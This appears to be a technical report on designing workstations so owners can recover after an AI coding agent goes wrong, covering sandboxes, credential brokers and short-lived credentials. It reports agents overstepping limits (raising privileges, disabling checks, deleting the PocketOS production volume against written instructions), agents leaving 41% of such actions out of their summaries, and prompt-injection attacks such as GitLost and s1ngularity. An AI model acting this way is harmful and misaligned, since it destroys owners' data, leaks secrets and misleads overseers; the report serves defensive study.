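# Designing for recoverability after an AI agent misbehaves on a workstation

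## What an agent on a workstation can reach, and what recovery has to restore

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command shell, to act on a computer. Developers now run agents on their own workstations, alongside their files, accounts and passwords, and desktop agents do similar work for people who don't use a terminal. These agents can delete the wrong folder or expose a key, and no known safeguard prevents every such incident. Recoverability is how completely and quickly the machine's owner can get back to a sound state after a session goes wrong. It depends mostly on how the owner set up the machine before the session.

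### How an agent comes to hold its user's authority

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only outputs text and has no direct access to the disk. The harness, an ordinary program running under the user's account, turns that text into commands.

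Operating systems grant permissions to accounts, and a program normally gets the permissions of the person who started it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, therefore describes the agent's reach this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a developer's machine, that reach extends well beyond the project to private key files, environment variables (named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts, often used to store keys), and command-line tools already signed in to a cloud provider or code host. The agent can use these tools without finding their passwords.

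Anthropic's Chrome extension shares the browser's login state with the agent, so the agent can use any site where the user is signed in, including Gmail. OpenAI warns users of its desktop agent that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account.

Harnesses set different limits by default. Codex starts in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on running commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets the agent write only in the current workspace and blocks network access, and the agent must ask before going further. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so connectors to outside services have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. Claude Code ships with its sandbox off and requires approval before each risky action, either from the user or from a second model that reviews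 the command. Once approved, a shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, according to Anthropic. Turning the sandbox on restricts where commands can write, but by default they can still read the whole computer. This includes files that hold credentials, or secrets (passwords, keys, tokens, cookies and any other data that proves identity to a service), because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. It is therefore nearly accurate to say that Claude Code's shell commands have the user's full authority by default, but saying the same of Codex would be an overstatement.

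Reading a file also creates copies of its contents. Anthropic notes in its comparison of isolation methods that the files an agent reads go to the model provider, with or without a sandbox. Claude Code also saves every message, tool call and result in a plain-text transcript on the user's disk. If it opens a file of passwords, they are therefore copied to two new places, even if nobody acts maliciously.

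### How sessions go wrong

The most ordinary cause is overreach, in which the agent does something it shouldn't to get around an obstacle. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agent Meltdowns*, with no attacker involved. They built a container, an isolated software environment, that intercepts system calls and web requests and returns simulated errors. Inside it, they gave agents small tasks such as summarizing a file or running a script. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four harnesses, including Codex, and ran a small pilot with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The researchers gave the coding agents full access to files and the shell, arguing that many people deploy them that way.

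They use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe behaviour that follows a harmless error: searching through unrelated files, raising the agent's own privileges, switching off security checks, contacting strangers. Of 2,000 runs with an injected error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity. The rate depended heavily on the obstacle, as the runs outside the pilot show:

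| Error the agent met | Runs | Share with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses further requests for now | 180 | 91.7% |
| File that only an administrator can read | 180 | 89.4% |
| Local file missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Permission denied on a local file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web address returns "not found" | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 180 | 14.4% |
| Script needs software that is missing | 180 | 10.6% |

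In one run, a GPT-5.4 agent exposed a credential while trying to report a single value from a file it lacked permission to open. It searched the machine and learned from a log of administrator commands that it could run such commands too. It then used them to print the entire environment, which contained both the requested value and the researchers' OpenAI key. It returned the value without opening the file.

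Every run behind the 65% figure contained an error by design, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. The severity scale also has low thresholds. An email that the agent prepared but never sent counts as medium, and in the administrator-file test the user had asked for the value that the agent went to such lengths to get. The language model that labelled the runs matched human experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels, but a second model found meltdowns in only 82% of a sample of the runs that the first had labelled as meltdowns. The comparison with error-free runs seems more reliable than the 65% figure. In 406 successful runs without an injected error, the same method found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but this may not help. Across four generations of OpenAI models, five of the thirteen behaviours became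 more frequent as capability rose, and more reasoning effort did not reduce meltdowns.

For recovery, the reporting figures matter more than the 65%. In their final messages to the user, agents did not mention 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they had successfully carried out. Disclosure was somewhat better in the Opus 4.8 pilot, where the agent omitted 32% of all such behaviours, attempted or completed, but 53 of the 80 runs still contained at least one. An owner who relies on the agent's summary will miss a good part of what happened. It is also hard to cut such sessions short without interrupting successful ones. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every run after five steps would have prevented half of the meltdowns but also cut off 35.5% of the successful error-free runs.

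A different cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. The harness appends tool output to the same prompt that holds the user's request, so a web page or a file in a downloaded project can contain text written to look like an order. OpenAI warns that this can lead an agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages, which reduces the exposure. Anthropic lists several defences of its own but says that no system is completely immune. The agent may take the same actions as in overreach, such as reading a key file or contacting an unfamiliar address, but here an attacker is trying to get the key.

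Malicious software can also drive an agent the user has already installed. On 26 August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account of the attack, which became known as s1ngularity. An automated check in the project's GitHub repository passed the title of each proposed code change to a shell without sanitizing it. The attackers proposed a change whose title contained commands that gave them a GitHub token with write access. They used the token to make the project's publishing workflow run their own script, which sent them the team's npm token.

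The poisoned packages stayed online for four hours. When installed, each ran a script that searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public repository through GitHub's command-line tool. Strumpflohner gives no figure for how often the AI tools complied, and an ordinary script can search a disk without them. The attack is therefore evidence that malware authors now look for agents, but weaker evidence that they need them. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers began logging in with the stolen GitHub tokens on 28 August and making victims' private repositories public, so some of the tokens still worked two days after the theft.

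### What has to be repaired

Whatever the cause, the damage falls under three heads, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Changed state means files, settings or database records that have been altered or deleted. Restoring them requires an earlier copy that the agent could not also destroy. Some changes are trivial to fix. Strumpflohner told Nx users to check their shell's startup file for an added line that shuts the computer down, and deleting the line repairs that damage entirely. Other changes can threaten a business, as with the loss of production data at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can later restore the earlier state exactly. Claude Code makes many of its own actions reversible by copying each file before editing it, but Anthropic says these copies cannot undo changes to remote databases or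 deployments.

Lost secrecy, or disclosure, is information reaching someone who did not have it. Restoring a laptop from backup does not make a stolen password any less useful to the thief, but the owner can revoke or rotate it. Revocation makes a credential stop working before it expires, which also stops any live services that still depend on it. Rotation takes longer because the owner issues a new credential and moves every user of the old one to it before revoking the old one. These remedies work only for credentials, since nobody can reissue a customer's medical history or a private codebase.

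Disclosure is also hard to rule out. The Nx advisory, which CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* reproduces, told users to check their GitHub accounts for a repository of their stolen data, but warned that GitHub might already have deleted it. It therefore advised them to rotate their GitHub and npm credentials, and any others that might have been in their environment variables.

The remaining kind of loss is effects on other people and systems. Jha and colleagues encountered one while setting up their study. An agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's website read every text file in that researcher's public code repositories instead. One file contained a well-known AI safety benchmark, with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved. Nothing on the researchers'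 disk needed restoring, and no secret had leaked. Such a case calls for an explanation to the people affected and, where they have lost something, compensation. Compensation is a further action, such as a refund, that makes up for an effect without restoring the exact earlier state.

A session's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose with the access it has. This depends on the set-up, so an owner can work it out before the agent starts. A session usually damages or discloses much less than this, but it is much harder to establish what it did. A small blast radius makes recovery easier because there is less to repair and less to investigate.

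### The example laptop

An invented case makes these quantities concrete. The example laptop belongs to an imaginary developer at a small company, and it holds eight credentials.

| | Credential | What it opens | Where it lies | When it stops working by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud sign-on session | Issues role credentials for the cloud account, each valid for one hour | Cloud credential folder | 16:30 (opened at 08:30) |
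| 2 | Static cloud key | The cloud account, directly | Cloud credential folder | Never |
| 3 | GitHub token | The company's code | Settings of the GitHub command-line tool | 90 days after issue |
| 4 | SSH key | Login to remote servers | SSH folder | Never |
| 5 | Package-publishing token | Release of new versions of the company's package | Settings of the package manager | Never |
| 6 | Production database password | Live customer data; four services share it | The project's .env file | Never |
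| 7 | Payment key | Charges and refunds | The same .env file | Never |
| 8 | Browser cookies | Company email | Browser profile | When the mail service ends the session |

A .env file is a plain text file of settings that a program loads when it starts. Each of the eight credentials is a bearer token, meaning it works for anyone who has a copy, without further proof. This includes the SSH key because, in this example, it has no passphrase. The one-hour role credentials are short-lived credentials, which expire on their own within minutes or hours. The sign-on session that issues them is a parent credential, and anyone who holds it can keep getting new ones until 16:30.

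At 09:00 the developer starts an agent without a sandbox. At 09:12 it reads the .env file and everything in the cloud credential folder. A failed database connection could prompt those reads as easily as a planted instruction could, so this example doesn't specify the cause. The session ends at 09:40. Someone notices a problem at 11:00, and revocation starts at 11:30.

That leaves 138 minutes between the read and the first revocation, and the agent was running for only 28 of them. Stopping it sooner would not have protected the four credentials it had already read: the sign-on session, the static cloud key, the database password and the payment key. Their values are in the session's transcript and have gone to the model provider. At 11:00, nobody knows whether they went anywhere else. The blast radius was wider, because the agent could also have read the other four credentials and used all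 eight to reach everything they open. The developer can leave those other four in place only if a record is good enough to show that the agent never read them.

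## Limiting what one session can damage

The agent on the example laptop could read all eight credentials because it ran under the developer's account and nothing else restricted which files it could read. The developer could have limited the potential damage by putting a boundary around the agent or by giving the credentials inside that boundary fewer permissions. Vendors write mostly about boundaries, but several of these would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, because the agent sent an ordinary authenticated request to a service that its task already involved.

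### Boundaries, from a sandbox to a separate machine

A command sandbox is the cheapest boundary, since the agent stays on the user's account. Its rules also bind every process that a command starts. Side by side, the defaults of Codex and Claude Code are:

| | Codex | Claude Code as shipped | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Most of the disk | The whole disk | The whole disk, with few exceptions |
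| Writing files | Workspace and temporary folders | Anywhere the user can, after approval | Working folder and a temporary folder |
| Network | Off | Open, after approval | Closed until the user or a reviewing model approves a domain |

For secrets, the first row matters most. Codex too allows broad reading by default, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI's Windows security gap gets a purpose-built fix*. Build tools need this access because they read libraries and settings from all over the disk. But a rule against writing doesn't stop the agent from reading a key file. Cutting off the network prevents a command from uploading the key directly, but the key still goes to the model provider with the rest of the prompt. The agent could also copy the key into a project file that the developer later publishes, or pass it to a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover, such as Claude Code's web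 fetcher.

Closing this gap takes explicit rules against reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a Codex profile, still in beta, that denies reads across the whole disk, then allows them in the project and the few system folders that common tools need. One more line hides .env files inside the project. In Claude Code, the owner can list credential files and environment variables to withhold, or stop sandboxed commands from reading the home folder at all. These sandbox rules apply only to shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, so an owner who hides the SSH folder from commands must also hide it from that tool.

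Sandboxes also break some tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work and most database drivers can't connect, even to a permitted host. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail too. Anthropic's workaround is to exclude the tool from the sandbox, which lets it run with the user's full access. Several of these tools store logins, so excluding even a few can remove much of the sandbox's protection. Anyone relying on this sandbox should also change two defaults: Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, and it may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after asking.

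A sandboxed session can also do damage later. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may run a script outside the sandbox after the agent has edited it. Both harnesses therefore protect some files inside the project. Codex makes the project's Git folder read-only, and Claude Code blocks changes to Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) and shell startup files. Neither can sensibly protect the build script, because the task may require editing it.

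Running the agent under a separate user account subjects the whole harness, including its file tools and connectors, to the operating system's ordinary file permissions. The agent can no longer read the developer's private files, provided their permissions exclude other accounts. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports that one of nine agents at a healthcare technology company had all of its credentials in a configuration file that any account on the machine could read. A separate account doesn't restrict network access without a firewall rule, and the developer has to install tools twice and sort out file ownership in a shared project folder.

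Codex can apply a version of this idea automatically on Windows, where its strongest sandbox runs commands under dedicated low-privilege accounts with firewall rules. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Without a sandbox, the owner has to catch harmful commands by reviewing them.

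A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, with only the files the owner puts there. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex with a firewall that permits only listed destinations. It also warns that if Codex runs with full access inside the container, a malicious project can send out anything in there, including Codex's own login. An owner can also accidentally remove this isolation by giving the agent access to the socket that controls Docker, which amounts to access to the host.

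Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. Maiti's design adds gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's system calls. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Maiti judged this acceptable because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. A developer who compiles large projects might notice the slowdown more.

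A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape even harder, but it takes up memory and disk space and adds a second set of tools to maintain. In practice, its weak points are the features that connect it to the host, such as shared folders. For example, the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), which Claude Code's sandbox requires on Windows, is a virtual machine that lets Linux commands start Windows programs on the host. To block this, the user has to install an optional filter in Claude Code's sandbox.

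An agent running on a remote machine can't reach anything on the owner's laptop unless the owner connects it. Codex's cloud service runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the owner has configured. The service then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. This is somewhat less convenient for the owner, because the agent works on a copy of the code, can't see local files, and can't run a test that needs a live secret. The agent can still damage or disclose whatever the owner has sent to the remote machine.

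### Keeping the secret outside the boundary

Some tasks need a credential. If the agent has to open a proposed code change on GitHub, something has to prove to GitHub that it may. A credential broker, a service outside the agent's reach that holds the secrets, can do this without handing over the token:

1. The owner stores the token in the broker and records which host it belongs to. The agent receives only a name, such as "github".
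2. The agent sends the broker a request that names the service and contains no secret.
3. The broker checks its policy. At a minimum, this says which services the agent may use. A stricter policy also limits operations, request sizes or the number of requests.
4. If the policy permits the request, the broker adds the token and sends it to the recorded host.
5. The broker returns the response to the agent.

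The token never enters the prompt or the transcript, so a later leak of either does not expose it. The broker has to sit behind one of the boundaries above. If it stores its secrets in a file that the agent's account can read, the agent can bypass the broker.

Claude Code's sandbox includes a small broker, which Anthropic calls masking. A sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command sends a web request to a permitted host, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, using a setting that Anthropic still labels experimental. On macOS, masking a credential file blocks access to it, so tools that rely on the file stop working. On Linux, if the owner supplies a search pattern to pick out the secret and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Most database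 drivers don't use the proxy, so masking is little help with a database password.

The published evidence for brokers is thin, and it comes from people with a stake in them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault made by Corvic AI, where all five of them work. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the company's sandbox, each with access to one service through the vault. All 16 scored probes, spread across seven categories, gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. Code without a credential made an authenticated request to GitHub. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, at 12 common file locations, or in the responses from three websites that echo back whatever they receive. A request to OpenAI's servers failed for lack of authentication,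 which suggests that the vault didn't attach the GitHub token to requests to other destinations.

The second service, which supplies economic data, didn't work. It takes its key in the web address, but the vault had stored the key for use in a header. Nothing leaked, and because the researchers scored functionality separately, the failure does not count against the 16. I read these results as a check that the product works as designed under favorable conditions. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, a hostile destination or an established set of prompt-injection attacks, and they call the study small.

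In Maiti's healthcare deployment, an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. The new design moves the keys to a broker, a second container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. Maiti, who designed the system, writes that this eliminates the whole class of exposure found in the audit. That follows from the design if the agent's container holds no keys, but it isn't a measurement of how well the broker resists attack. Maiti also calls the Kubernetes version the "target architecture", after three generations of hardened virtual machines, so the reported 90 days of operation may provide little evidence about the broker.

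Ordinary carelessness is a better argument for brokers. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a marketplace, searched their text and code for signs of leaks, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They confirmed problems in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 83 were malicious and 437 were just badly written.

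The badly written skills accounted for 1,371 of the 1,708 issues, and 1,007 of those 1,371 (73.5%) were debug logging. A developer adds a line that prints a key, or a response containing one, to check that the script works, and leaves it in. An ordinary program would show that output on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness captures it and puts it in the prompt, where anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it. The 73.5% is a share of issues, so a skill with several such lines counts several times, and it excludes the malicious skills. These leaks are hard to avoid through care alone, but with a broker, the script never has the key and so cannot print it.

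### Access that the agent can misuse without copying it

A broker prevents the agent from copying a secret, but the agent can still misuse the access that the secret grants. In July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, a demonstration of this on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an agent in response to events in a code repository. The workflow Noma tested read newly assigned issues and could reply to them in public. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The researchers opened an issue with instructions hidden in its text. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

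The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the attacker neither needed nor stole any credentials. A broker that checked only which service the agent was using would have approved both reading the private repository and commenting in public, because the workflow was allowed to do both. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes the case as an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. I think the permissions are the part to fix, because prompt injection has no reliable cure and an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code.

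A credential's scope is the set of resources and operations it covers. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying scores for likelihood and impact. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the reasoning is sound, because a token that can write to everything keeps that scope when it is stored in a vault.

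A sensible default is therefore a read-only credential for the one repository or database the task concerns, with a separate write credential that the agent gets only when it needs one. Read-only access protects against changes but not against disclosure, as GitLost shows, so the owner also has to limit what the agent can read. Production should have its own accounts, which no credential on the developer's workstation can open. Development can then use a test database with invented customers. This makes testing less realistic, and a person will need to look at the occasional bug that appears only with live data.

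### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live service. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the volume, which held the production database.

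When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but Crane's post does establish that the agent had been given written instructions against destructive commands and that nothing enforced them.

Crane and Railway agree that the token had sweeping authority, but differ on whether PocketOS could have had a narrower one. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning of what else it could do, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens could cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token could be confined to one environment. Railway also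 had a separate sign-in system for outside apps, with finer permissions. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Both accounts may be largely right. The three token scopes differ in which resources they cover, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any token limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss. But if the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, even the narrowest token able to edit them could probably also have deleted the live volume.

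The same access could also delete the backups. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, Crane writes, and its documentation said that wiping the volume deleted them. He restored from the newest copy he could find elsewhere, which was three months old. On Saturday, people came to his customers to collect cars they had reserved, but the reservations were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and email. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

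On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Cooper confirmed this to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS recovered all its data. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say whether Railway restored the data from the off-site copies or from those backups.

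No customer could have planned on this outcome. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had been deleted on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident, which its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives as the reason.

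A sandbox with the network off would have blocked the agent's request. A list of permitted domains probably would not have, because staging and production shared one API address, and work on staging could easily require it. A broker would have helped only if its policy blocked deletions. A broker that only added the token would have forwarded the request.

### The example laptop under each setup

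For the example laptop, we assume that the developer's home folder is private, that the .env file is in the project folder but not in the shared repository, and that the agent works directly on the project folder unless it has a remote machine. The numbers refer to the eight credentials introduced earlier.

| Setup | Out of the agent's reach | Still readable |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox with default read access | None | All eight |
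| Command sandbox and file tools, both barred from reading outside the project | 1–5, 8 | Database password (6), payment key (7) |
| Separate user account | 1–5, 8 | Database password, payment key |
| Container | 1–5, 8 | Database password, payment key |
| Container, with a broker holding the payment key | 1–5, 7, 8 | Database password |
| Virtual machine with a shared project folder | 1–5, 8 | Database password, payment key |
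| Remote machine with a fresh copy of the repository | All eight | None |

Four of these setups leave the same two credentials readable. A virtual machine is much harder to break out of than a command sandbox, but the agent can read any file the developer has shared with it without breaking out. The remote machine does better only because the .env file isn't copied to it. That machine will need its own credential to fetch the code, and a read-only token for that one repository is enough.

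The developer can get most of the same benefit on the laptop by replacing the two live secrets in the .env file with a password for a test database and a payment key that works only in test mode. If the agent had also run in a container, its reads at 09:12 would have found no cloud credentials and nothing that gives access to production.

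## Short-lived credentials and the credentials that issue them

Containers and test credentials limit what an agent can read. The owner can also use short-lived credentials, which expire whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so any that the agent reads are useful only briefly. But if the agent can also read the credential used to issue new ones, the short lifetime protects very little.

### How a machine gets a credential that expires

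On a workstation, the usual route is a sign-on through the browser. In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, it works roughly as AWS's *Amazon IAM Identity Center concepts* sets out:

1. The developer runs a login command, which opens the company's sign-in page.
2. After the developer signs in, the sign-on service returns an access token and a refresh token, and the command-line tool saves both on disk.
3. The tool presents the access token, names an account and a role (a set of permissions), and receives role credentials.
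4. The tool uses the role credentials until they expire, then repeats step 3.
5. When the access token expires, the tool uses the refresh token to get another, until the sign-on session ends.

AWS role credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. The sign-on session lasts eight hours by default, according to AWS's *IAM Identity Center adds session management features* (2022). The example laptop uses both defaults.

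Step 3 uses token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard protocol for this, covering impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the user to the service, while a delegated token also identifies the program acting for the user, so the service's logs can distinguish the agent from its owner.

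SSH certificates do the same job for server logins. A certificate authority signs the developer's public key together with an expiry time, and servers that trust the authority accept the key until then. They check the time only at login, so a connection that is already open stays open after the certificate expires.

A project can also publish packages without storing a publishing token. The build service gives each run a signed, short-lived token that identifies the run's repository and workflow. The package registry accepts the upload if these match the publisher the project has registered. This would remove the publishing token from the example laptop, but it would make the GitHub token more valuable, since someone who can change the workflow can publish through it. The s1ngularity attackers did something similar when they made Nx's publishing workflow run their script.

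A short lifetime also doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the build. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says they extracted the short-lived token from the build machine's memory. They didn't need to change the publishing workflow. The malicious packages stole credentials from the developers and build systems that installed them, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

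### How long a copied credential stays useful

The exposure window of a copied credential is

exposure = (the earlier of expiry and effective revocation) − time of reading.

Effective revocation is the moment when services start refusing the credential, which can be well after someone presses the button.

Suppose the example laptop's cloud folder also holds a role credential that the sign-on session issued at 08:50 and that expires at 09:50. The agent reads it at 09:12, so it is exposed for 38 minutes, and it expires 70 minutes before anyone notices a problem. The static cloud key in the same folder works until someone revokes it at 11:30, so it is exposed for 138 minutes.

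The 38 minutes is fairly typical. If a tool replaces each credential when it expires, a credential read at a random moment has between zero and its full lifetime T remaining, with every value equally likely. The average is T/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. If the tool renews credentials r minutes before they expire, the average rises to (T + r)/2. Ogawa explains in *Fixing AWS Login Credentials Expiring After 15 Minutes* that AWS's newer login command issues 15-minute credentials and renews them five minutes before they expire. The average is therefore 10 minutes rather than 7.5. An agent's reads aren't random, however, and a credential it reads just after running a cloud command may be nearly new.

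How short a credential's lifetime needs to be depends on how quickly thieves act. The fastest measurement comes from *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), by the security blog CyberDesserts, which planted decoy AWS keys on AI infrastructure for five days in May 2026. Six separate operators harvested keys and tested most of them against AWS in under 90 seconds. For a key that ends up in an agent's transcript, 90 seconds is closer to a worst case than a typical delay, because these operators were already scanning for such keys and testing a key doesn't yet do damage.

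Other thieves take longer to do damage. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a company whose developer's GitHub token was stolen in the s1ngularity attack. Attackers first used the token later that day, but the search for more secrets that led to serious damage began two days after the theft. Google Cloud also describes an intrusion in late 2025 that used AWS keys probably leaked in 2022. Thieves who wait often find that the key still works. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 publicly leaked AWS keys still worked when retested in August 2026, and the median working key was five years old. Truffle sells tools for finding such keys, but *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports a similar problem on websites, where exposed credentials stay public for 12 months on average and only about 10% disappear in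 the first month.

cloudmagazin (2026) argues that most attacks unfold over days or weeks, and calls a case in which an attacker became a cloud administrator in eight minutes an outlier. Its main evidence is that intruders in incidents handled by the security firm Mandiant had a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025. Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before someone detects it, so it says little about how quickly intruders use a stolen key. It does suggest that 138 minutes is a fast response, and that expiry will often end an exposure long before the owner could.

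The table applies these speeds to several credential lifetimes. It assumes that the credential is read at a random moment and replaced when it expires, and that the thief gets no other credential.

| Lifetime | Average exposure if revocation comes after 138 minutes | Chance it still works 90 seconds after the read | Chance it still works after two days, if nobody revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 90% | None |
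| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 97.5% | None |
| 12 hours | 125 minutes | 99.8% | None |
| 90 days | 138 minutes | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| No expiry | 138 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Keeping a credential's lifetime under a day gives nearly all the protection that a short lifetime can offer against thieves who are slow to use what they steal. An automated thief will usually act before even a 15-minute credential expires, but will have only minutes to use it. When an agent exceeds its task and reads a key, there may be no thief, only a copy in the transcript and another at the model provider. If the key were a 12-hour credential, both copies would be useless by the next morning.

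### The parent credential in the same folder

This assumes the agent copied only the short-lived credential, but on the example laptop it read the whole cloud folder, which also contains the sign-on session. Griggs explains in *Single sign-on, double trouble* that AWS's command-line tool saves the access and refresh tokens there in plain text by default, and the account and role names in a file nearby. Anyone with a copy of these files can request role credentials from another computer. When the access token expires, they can use the refresh token to get a new one.

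The sign-on session can therefore issue new credentials until 16:30. If the company revokes only the session at 11:30, a role credential issued at 11:29 remains valid for almost another hour.

| What a thief has from the 09:12 read | What the company revokes at 11:30 | Cloud access ends | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role credential only | Nothing | 09:50 | 38 minutes |
| Static cloud key | The key | 11:30 | 138 minutes |
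| Sign-on session | The session and all role credentials | 11:30 | 138 minutes |
| Sign-on session | The session only | 12:29 | 197 minutes |
| Sign-on session | Nothing | 17:29 | 497 minutes |

A short-lived credential effectively lasts as long as the longest-lived parent credential the agent can reach, plus one child lifetime unless someone also revokes the children. If the agent can read its parent, the one-hour credential is no better than the static key in this incident, and it is worse if the company forgets to revoke the children. On AWS, a static key can also issue temporary credentials that survive its deletion, so 138 minutes for the key is a minimum. The sign-on session still has one advantage over the key, since it ends the same day even if nobody notices anything.

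This rule also fails if a child credential can create new credentials. In Google Cloud's s1ngularity case, the attackers used the stolen GitHub token to extract a service account's credentials from the build system. They used those to obtain temporary AWS credentials for a deployment role that had permission to create other roles, then created one with full administrator rights. They went from the stolen token to administrator rights in less than 72 hours. They then copied stored files and destroyed production servers and databases. The new role had no expiry date, so waiting for the temporary credentials to expire would not have removed the attackers.

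Agents add parent credentials of their own. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools and found that many store their credentials in plain text at predictable locations in the user's home folder. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, a login to Kiro, the company's coding tool, can last up to 90 days, and the setting that allows this may be on by default.

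### Why a revoked session can leave working credentials

A service can check a token with its issuer on every request. Revocation then takes effect at once, but every request has to wait for the issuer and fails if the issuer is down. Many services instead check the issuer's signature and the expiry time in the token, which they can do without contacting anyone. This check doesn't detect revocation, so a revoked token works until it expires.

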